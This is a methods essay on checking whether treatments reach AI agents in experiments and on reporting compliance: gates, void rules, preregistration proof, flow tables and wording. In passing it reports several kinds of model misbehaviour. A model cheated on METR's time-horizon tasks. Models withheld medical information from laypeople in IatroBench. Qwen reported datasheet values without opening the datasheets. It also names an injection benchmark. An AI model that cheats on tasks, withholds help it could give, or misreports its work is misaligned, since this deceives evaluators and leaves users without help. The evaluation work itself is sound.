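Panossian acknowledges that the study had no positive control, which was an important gap in the rules, so even a valid run could not show that the method could detect an effect of the expected size. A gate for an agent experiment can include a positive control, such as the random number that only an agent with a working Python tool can read.

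Marsden and colleagues similarly use "void" for a failure of the apparatus that is not evidence about the agents. In one experiment, which involved no language model, saboteurs damaged mine supports at night and a tribunal later decided who was responsible. The treatment was one additional truthful eyewitness. They ran 44 pairs of simulations, each pair with and without this witness. For every pair, they checked that the crime and the physical damage were the same, that exactly one witness had been added, and that no errors had occurred. All 44 pairs passed.

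Such strict matching is possible because the simulation is deterministic, but most agent experiments are not. The way the researchers handled missing witnesses is easier to copy. In 8 of 176 acts of sabotage, no suitable witness was available, so the treatment took place in 95% of cases. The researchers recorded these eight cases and did not retry them. Retrying until a witness was available would have favoured situations with more people nearby.

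### A model gate for the Python experiment

The Python team could have registered the following gate. It assumes 200 tasks, one run per task in each arm, and a benefit of 20 points where code runs.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Delivery | Every request in a treated run contains the planned tool description, and no control request does |
| Execution | At least one Python program finishes without an error, and its result appears in the next request |
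| Fault | The harness loses or misplaces the description, changes or blocks a valid call, or fails to return a result |
| Evidence | Saved requests and process logs, never the agent's account. If a log entry is missing, a second saved record may replace it. A run with neither counts as a fault |
| Pilot | 29 tasks from the same source but outside the 200, with one treated run each. Delivery must succeed in all 29 and execution in at least 25 |
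| Unit | The team classifies each run but applies the decision to the whole experiment. Every run stays in the comparison as assigned |
| Access | A script reports the compliance counts. Nobody sees the scores until the team has recorded the gate's decision |

After the main experiment, the gate leads to one of these actions.

| Branch | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | At most 4 runs have a fault, and at least 140 treated runs executed code | Open the scores, and report the effect as assigned and the complier effect |
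| Repair | More than 4 runs have a fault | Keep the scores sealed, fix the fault, repeat the pilot and rerun both arms in full. The team may do this once |
| Void, execution only | At most 4 runs have a fault, but fewer than 140 treated runs executed code | Draw no conclusion about working Python. Report the effect of offering the tool |
| Void, whole experiment | More than 4 runs have a fault after the repair | Draw no conclusion about Python, and publish the counts and the cause |

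The limit of 4 faults follows from the size of the arms. Each run counts for half a percentage point, so 4 faulty runs can change the difference between the arms by at most 2 points. A team that needed a more precise estimate would set a lower limit.

In the original experiment, 30 runs made calls that produced no working code. If the harness caused those failures, the gate leads the team to repair it. But even if all 30 had worked, only 90 runs would have executed code, well short of 140. If the agent's own programs were wrong, there is no fault to repair. The team can then report 6 points as the effect of offering Python, but it can't claim that computation does or doesn't help the agent.

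The pilot would almost certainly have revealed the problem, because an execution rate of 30% would produce about 9 executions in 29 runs instead of 25. The team could then have rewritten the tool's description, chosen tasks that need computation, or registered only the question of whether to offer the tool.

The team should test the gate's software with planted faults before relying on it. Kadu and colleagues' registered plan for EnvOS contained a rule that their software never enforced.

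### Discarding unwelcome results

The most serious objection to gates is that they give researchers an official reason to discard results they dislike. Complicated software nearly always has some fault, so a team that looks for one only after a disappointing score will probably find one.

How much reruns raise the false-positive rate depends on whether the scores affect the decision to rerun. Suppose a treatment does nothing and each experiment has a 5% chance of a false positive. A team that runs the experiment three times and reports the best result has a 14% chance of a false positive (1 − 0.95³). If reruns depend on compliance alone and only the last attempt counts, the chance stays at 5%. The compliance gate should also apply to whole experiments, because removing single runs can bias a comparison even when nobody has looked at the scores.

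Keeping the scores hidden is hard with agents because someone who reads a transcript to find out why a tool failed will often see whether the agent solved the task. Engineers can avoid this by reproducing the fault on pilot tasks, or by working from tool logs that leave out the agent's final answer. Salomon and colleagues' ban on reading replies also meant that nobody could notice the six empty ones during collection. A script that counts empty replies would have detected them without revealing any scores.

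Marsden and colleagues' records show the value and limits of void rules. In one experiment, they replaced their simulated minds with a language model for 12 runs. They voided five of these because it was unclear which model had produced the replies, and collected replacements under a stricter rule that required an exact match. They also voided three cells of the wider project and collected them again with the same random seeds, so they could not pick luckier seeds.

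Uncertainty about which model was used has no obvious connection with how well a run went, and the researchers kept a result that was unfavourable to their own design. When another agent had reserved a resource, their simulated minds tried to use it about 40 times per run, whereas the language model stopped after one to three attempts. These points make it less likely that the researchers voided runs to improve their results.

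However, they did not keep a systematic history of voided runs for one experiment, and the surviving records give different counts. They also destroyed a contaminated first collection before looking at it. This kept its results from influencing them, but nobody else can now check the reason for discarding it. A preregistration should therefore require the team to keep every voided run, with its date and the rule it failed.

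### Voiding sound data over a bookkeeping fault

A strict gate can also reject good data. Panossian's study had 13 validity checks per stage. The first stage passed all of them, but the second failed one, which required every sample to finish on the first attempt. Three program runs had timed out while verifying stored timestamp files, before reading any data specific to their samples. After Panossian repeated those runs, all 320 samples were complete, and a check of 1,280 file hashes found no mismatch.

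The registered rule required every validity check to pass, and the study's software marked the second stage as invalid. Panossian nevertheless reported it as a valid stage that did not support the hypothesis, arguing that the counter described the run's history rather than its data. The paper is inconsistent about this. It identifies the counter with a condition on the registered list of grounds for invalidity, but elsewhere says that the stage passed every condition on that list.

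The decision mattered because the second stage contained the study's only strong result. On one measure, labelled instructions made the two models' programs more similar (p = 0.00125), although the effect was much smaller in the other version of the analysis. Under the registered rule, Panossian could not have drawn any conclusion from this result.

The data appear sound, and discarding them over three local timeouts would have been wasteful. But the rule was meant to prevent choices such as deciding, after a check has failed, that it was only bookkeeping. It would be better to sort the checks in advance, so that a failure affecting the treatment or the data voids the arm, while one affecting only the records leads to a second check against other evidence. Panossian recommends that future plans also include a limited retry policy for infrastructure failures, with full disclosure and hashes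 to confirm that the data are unchanged.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, examined whether small code models repair their programs better when they see their failed code, facts from running it, or both. The study gave separate verdicts on the statistical result and the software audit. If an audit failed, the original statistical verdict stayed on record and a dated amendment explained the problem, so readers can see what the data showed and why they might distrust it. This approach suits minor faults, but if the treatment never reached the model, the statistical verdict should not count as evidence about the treatment.

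### Proof that the plan came first

A gate protects against hindsight only if it existed before the results. Many researchers keep their plans in Git, a system that stores each version of a set of files as a *commit* with a date and a unique identifier. The identifier depends on the content, so any change to the wording of the rules would change it. But authors control the date, and they can rewrite a repository's history before publishing it.

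Bronder strengthened this evidence by having the software record the commit's identifier in every run's log and flag any uncommitted changes. For one main experiment, Bronder committed the rules 18 seconds before the launch, and the log shows that commit with no uncommitted changes. The log for a smaller experiment in the same series does flag uncommitted changes, so its identifier does not fully describe what ran. Bronder wrote the rules for the first experiment while it was running, but before reading any results.

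Bronder argues that faking this order would require fabricating logs of runs that lasted hours. But a dishonest researcher could run the experiment, write rules to suit the results, then run it again and report only the second run, whose logs would be genuine. Bronder acknowledges that the author controls the commit dates, and plans to use a third-party registry and cryptographic timestamps for the next series.

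Panossian had an independent timestamping service sign a hash of the plan, and three public calendar servers also recorded the hash. Panossian then assigned the treatment by combining the hash with a random number that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was due to publish about two hours later. Changing one letter of the plan afterwards would have produced a different assignment. This is strong evidence that the plan came before the assignment, but it does not prove that there was only one plan. Panossian discloses three earlier attempts to seal one.

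| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit in the researchers' own repository | The exact wording of the rules | When the researchers wrote them |
| Commit identifier in each run's log | Which version of the rules the run used | Whether there were earlier, unreported runs |
| Independent timestamp | That the plan existed by a certain time | Whether the researchers sealed other plans too |
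| Third-party registry | That the plan existed by a certain time, with a lasting entry that others can find | Whether the researchers had already collected data |

A signature on the plan helps establish the plan's date only if readers can verify the signature. In Salomon and colleagues' study, the lead researcher signed the plan through an external channel, but the team acknowledges that its published files are not enough to verify the signature.

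A registry such as the Open Science Framework keeps a dated, read-only copy of a plan. Its main advantage over a timestamp is that entries normally become public, which makes it harder to register several plans and mention only the successful one. Like the other methods, it can't detect a secret first run. In a *Registered Report*, a journal reviews and accepts the plan before data collection, so outside reviewers can also check whether the gate makes sense. Neither Panossian nor Salomon and colleagues used one.

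The methods work best together. The Python team could deposit its plan and the gate's code in a registry, then have the harness write the registry entry and the commit identifier into every run's log. The registry would date the rules, and the logs would show that the runs used them.

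## Reporting compliance alongside the result

Most readers of the Python experiment will see the success rate for each arm but never open the registry entry or the logs, so the team should print the compliance counts next to those rates.

### A flow table for the Python experiment

The table below shows both arms at each stage from assignment to score. In this hypothetical example, the hash check found the tool's description in every treated run and in no control run, and the grader could read every final answer.

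| Runs | Treated arm | Control arm | Losses in the treated arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 200 | 200 | |
| Delivered (tool description in every request) | 200 | 0 | None |
| Called | 90 | 0 | 110 runs in which the agent had the tool but made no call |
| Executed without error | 60 | 0 | 30 runs with calls but no working code, cause not established |
| Parsed (final answer readable) | 200 | 200 | None |
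| Scored | 200 | 200 | None |
| Solved | 112 | 100 | |

Of the 200 runs assigned to the treated arm, only 60 ran with Python, but all 200 were scored because a run without Python still produces an answer. A report that gave only the assigned and scored counts would show 200 for both, making the arm look complete.

These counts support a result of two sentences:

> The agent succeeded on 112 of 200 tasks (56%) when offered a Python tool and on 100 of 200 (50%) without it, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 16). The model received the tool's description in all 200 treated runs, but the agent called the tool in only 90 and executed code without error in 60, so the experiment does not establish whether working Python helps.

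The complier effect of 20 points can follow further down, with its much wider interval and the exclusion restriction it depends on.

A team can honestly record "cause not established", but it should try to find the cause before publishing, because the gate handles harness faults differently from faulty programs.

Every row of a flow table has to count runs. In StableToolBench, a benchmark for tool use that Zhang discusses, the main results come from running each model once and grading its outputs three times. The three grades of an output show how much the grader varies, and they count as one run. StableToolBench also kept only the 765 of its 1,100 original tasks that were judged solvable. A flow table for such an experiment needs a row above "assigned" for the removed tasks, because the result applies only to the ones that were kept.

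### When the counting rule changes the answer

The Python experiment has a score for every run. When an experiment is missing scores, its report should give the effect under each defensible way of counting the unscored runs, because the choice of method can reverse a finding.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models give doctors medical information that they withhold from patients. In each of its 22 pairs of scenarios, a layperson and a physician ask about the same clinical problem. A scorer rated each reply for omission harm, from 0 (nothing important missing) to 4 (no help at all). The gap is the layperson's score minus the physician's, so a positive gap means the layperson got less information.

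One of the six models, GPT-5.2, returned no text for 73 of 220 physician prompts (33%) and for none of the 220 layperson prompts. Gringras calculated the gap from a smaller set of replies, which included 18 empty ones, 17 of them to physician prompts.

| Rule for empty replies | GPT-5.2's gap |
|---|---|
| Score them as 4 | −0.52 |
| Exclude them, as preregistered | +0.41 |

Scoring the empty replies as 4 reflects what users would have received under those settings, since a blank reply gives a doctor no help. Excluding them limits the result to replies GPT-5.2 wrote, but the excluded runs come almost entirely from one arm, and the remaining physician prompts may differ from those removed. Gringras reports both figures and lists the empty replies by scenario and arm, so readers can see how uneven the loss was.

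The cause of the empty replies is still unknown. The software labelled 85 of the 86 empty replies in the main run as filtered for content, but it applied that label to any reply that used more than 100 tokens and contained no text. All 85 had used the full allowance of 2,048 tokens, which no GPT-5.2 reply with text did. They may have run out of tokens before producing any text, or a filter may have removed it. The distinction matters because a filter would be evidence of how the product treats doctors, whereas Gringras could have raised the token limit. The provider's stated reason for stopping might have settled the question, but the software did not save it.

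Unreadable outputs raise the same problem. InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in tool results, reports its attack success rate both with and without invalid outputs in the denominator, as Zhang notes. A report that includes only one rate should at least give the counts readers need to calculate the other.

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar dispute over how to score runs in which the model cheated, though it did not involve treatment delivery. METR measures a *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Its estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating runs, and METR called none of the three robust. A reader who saw only one figure, without its counting rule, could not have known that another rule could change it more than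 twentyfold.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical researchers have a standard for this kind of table. CONSORT 2025, the current reporting guideline for randomised trials, includes a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. Several of the guideline's items have close counterparts in agent experiments.

| CONSORT 2025 asks for | Counterpart in an agent experiment |
|---|---|
| Numbers in each group who were assigned, received the intended intervention and entered the main analysis | Runs assigned, delivered, called, executed and scored in each arm |
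| Losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons | A reason for every lost run |
| The intervention as staff actually delivered it, including how well participants adhered | Logged prompts and settings, the model that the provider reports, and the compliance rate |
| Important changes after the trial began, with reasons | Departures from the preregistration |

CONSORT sets no minimum for adherence. Under its guidelines, researchers report what happened and readers judge whether adherence was sufficient. A diagram for an agent experiment needs more rows than a typical trial diagram, because "received the intended intervention" could mean that the intervention was delivered, called or executed.

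Official guidance on evaluating AI is much newer. NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover language models and agents, and one of its three sections deals with analysing and reporting results.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, and to record the model version, provider, code commit and all settings. It also asks them to start with small runs to confirm that everything works. These records would let a team calculate most of the flow table, but the document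 does not ask evaluators to report a compliance rate or show that an intervention took place in each run.

Its scope explains part of this omission. It mainly covers automated tests of what a model can do, and it excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, although many of its practices also apply to agents. But it does cover experiments in which evaluators change a prompt or setting to improve a model's performance, and it recommends documenting the change and its effect on the results. An evaluator could follow this advice exactly, report that high reasoning effort made no difference, and never learn that a gateway had dropped the setting.

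The Network also recommends reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and odd outputs. For a compliance check, evaluators need to read transcripts of successful runs as well. Qwen gave correct values for Infineon's datasheets without ever opening a datasheet, so those values would not have stood out as failures.

Only one researcher, Zhang, comes close to asking for compliance rates. In a review checklist, Zhang asks for the trigger rate, the definition of a trigger, and separate results for tasks with and without one, whenever an agent can choose whether to use a tool or skill. This would cover the 90 calls in the Python experiment, but not treatments the agent doesn't choose, such as an instruction or a temperature setting. For those, Zhang asks researchers to state what each arm receives, which they could do from the plan without checking any requests.

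### Disclosing departures from the plan

A flow table does not show whether the researchers followed their own rules. Gringras compares the registered tests with the actual ones in a table that has a column for deviations. These are some of its entries, in shortened form:

| Registered | Done |
|---|---|
| Score every reply in the main run with the detailed method, and exclude pilot data | Scored 245 of the 3,600 replies, and added 540 from a pilot |
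| Use no system prompt | Added a generic one-sentence system prompt |
| Exclude empty replies when testing each model for omission harm | Scored them as 4 |
| Revise the detailed method if its agreement with physicians is too low | Did not run this check |

The deviation in the third entry changes a result. All six models passed the test of omission harm as Gringras ran it, but GPT-5.2 does not pass under the registered rule, which also averages the scores by scenario (p = 0.08). Gringras gives both results, so readers can see the deviation's effect.

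Gringras never ran the planned check of the detailed scoring method against physicians. In that method, Claude Opus 4.6 scored replies using a protocol written by a physician, and the plan required a revision if its agreement with physicians, measured by kappa, fell below 0.60. Two physicians did score 100 replies, but Gringras compared their scores with those of a simpler automated judge. Only 7 of the 100 replies also had scores from the detailed method. For omission harm, those 7 averaged 1.43 under the detailed method, while the two physicians' scores averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Seven replies are too few to judge the method's accuracy, and the physicians used the simpler judge's more lenient rubric. The average gap between laypeople and physicians is 0.38 under the detailed method and 0.22 under the simpler judge, so the gap's direction is better supported than its size. Readers who don't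 know about the missing check might trust the larger figure too much.

Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, discloses a breach of a rule about access to results. The study trained sixty small systems, called societies, to do chains of arithmetic. Each society calls one language model four times in succession, passing information between calls as lists of numbers. The main treatment is a mask that hides from each call the parts of the problem that belong to the other calls.

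The plan barred the final evaluation until all sixty societies had finished training. But the software evaluated each society as soon as it was ready, and 59 of the 60 evaluations ran before the last training finished. Marincat therefore saw results before correcting an error in the study's files and running the program that produced the verdicts.

The correction looks harmless because the right number did not depend on anyone's score. It changed the expected number of test cases for one diagnostic from 1,224 to 2,448, because the file had assumed two phrasings of each case and the frozen evaluation used four. Marincat had also archived the decision rules publicly before training, which makes them hard to change unnoticed. The embargo would have further protected against choices such as which runs to repeat. Marincat states that runs were repeated only after logged infrastructure failures,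 but readers have to rely on the incident records for that.

Marincat also discloses that the transcripts of its mask tests were not kept. Before a rented machine could train any society, it had to pass a test checking that rewriting the hidden text left the call's output exactly the same. Without the transcripts, nobody else can confirm that every machine passed. The results provide some indirect reassurance. Masked and unmasked societies were paired, with the same starting weights and training examples, so a mask that did nothing should have left the two almost identical. Instead, the masked societies were more accurate by a median of about 85 percentage points. The mask clearly changed something, although this does not prove that it hid exactly the planned text.

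### Wording the conclusion

The team can write its possible conclusions before it has results. The Network's definition of preregistration includes approving draft reports before testing starts, and Panossian's plan included sentences written for each possible outcome.

If the Python experiment had ended with 101 tasks solved in the treated arm and 100 in the control arm, the conclusions the team could justify would depend on the compliance counts.

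| Case | Wording that the evidence allows | Wording that it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Void arm: description missing from 80 of 200 treated runs | "The harness failed to deliver the tool in 80 of 200 runs. The experiment is void and supports no conclusion about Python." | "The tool had no effect." |
| Null result, high compliance: code executed in 190 of 200 | "Code executed in 190 of 200 runs, with no detectable effect on success (0.5 points, 95% interval −9 to 10)." | "Python makes no difference." |
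| Null result, low compliance: code executed in 60 of 200 | "Offering the tool had no detectable effect on success (0.5 points, 95% interval −9 to 10). Code executed in only 60 of 200 runs, so the effect of working Python remains unknown." | "Computation does not help this agent." |

The two null results have identical scores but support different conclusions about how much Python helps when it works. When code executed in 190 runs, dividing the estimated effect by the compliance rate gives a complier effect between −10 and 11 points, so the team can rule out a large benefit. When code executed in only 60 runs, the range is −31 to 34 points, so Python could still add 30 points whenever it works.

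Even with full compliance, a team that detects no effect can conclude that there is none only if the whole interval for the effect lies within a range the team declared negligible in advance. Gringras had predicted that models with more safety training would have a larger gap between laypeople and physicians. The correlation across five models was only 0.10 (p = 0.475), but a further test failed to show that it was close enough to zero to be negligible. The data therefore neither support nor refute the prediction.

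Two arms can also look alike because both failed, so Marincat's rules allowed a verdict of "no practical difference" only if both groups of societies could do the task. Two of the planned comparisons did not meet this condition, and Marincat reported them as inconclusive.

The same study shows how to word a result when agents receive a treatment but show no detectable use of it. To test whether the mask helps only by telling each call which part of the problem is its own, Marincat gave some unmasked societies labels that marked each part as "mine" or "other". To check whether the societies used the labels, the study moved the labels and measured how often the answers followed. The check required at least 11 of the 12 societies to follow the labels 90% of the time. None did, and their rates of 3.8% to 6.0% were close to the 5.9% expected by chance.

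Marincat can report that masking beat unmasked text with labels, because the labels were in the text these societies read. But no society used the labels, so the experiment could not show whether knowing its own part would have helped an unmasked society as much as the mask did. Marincat calls that question "unresolved rather than refuted" and reports the failed check in the abstract, next to the main result.
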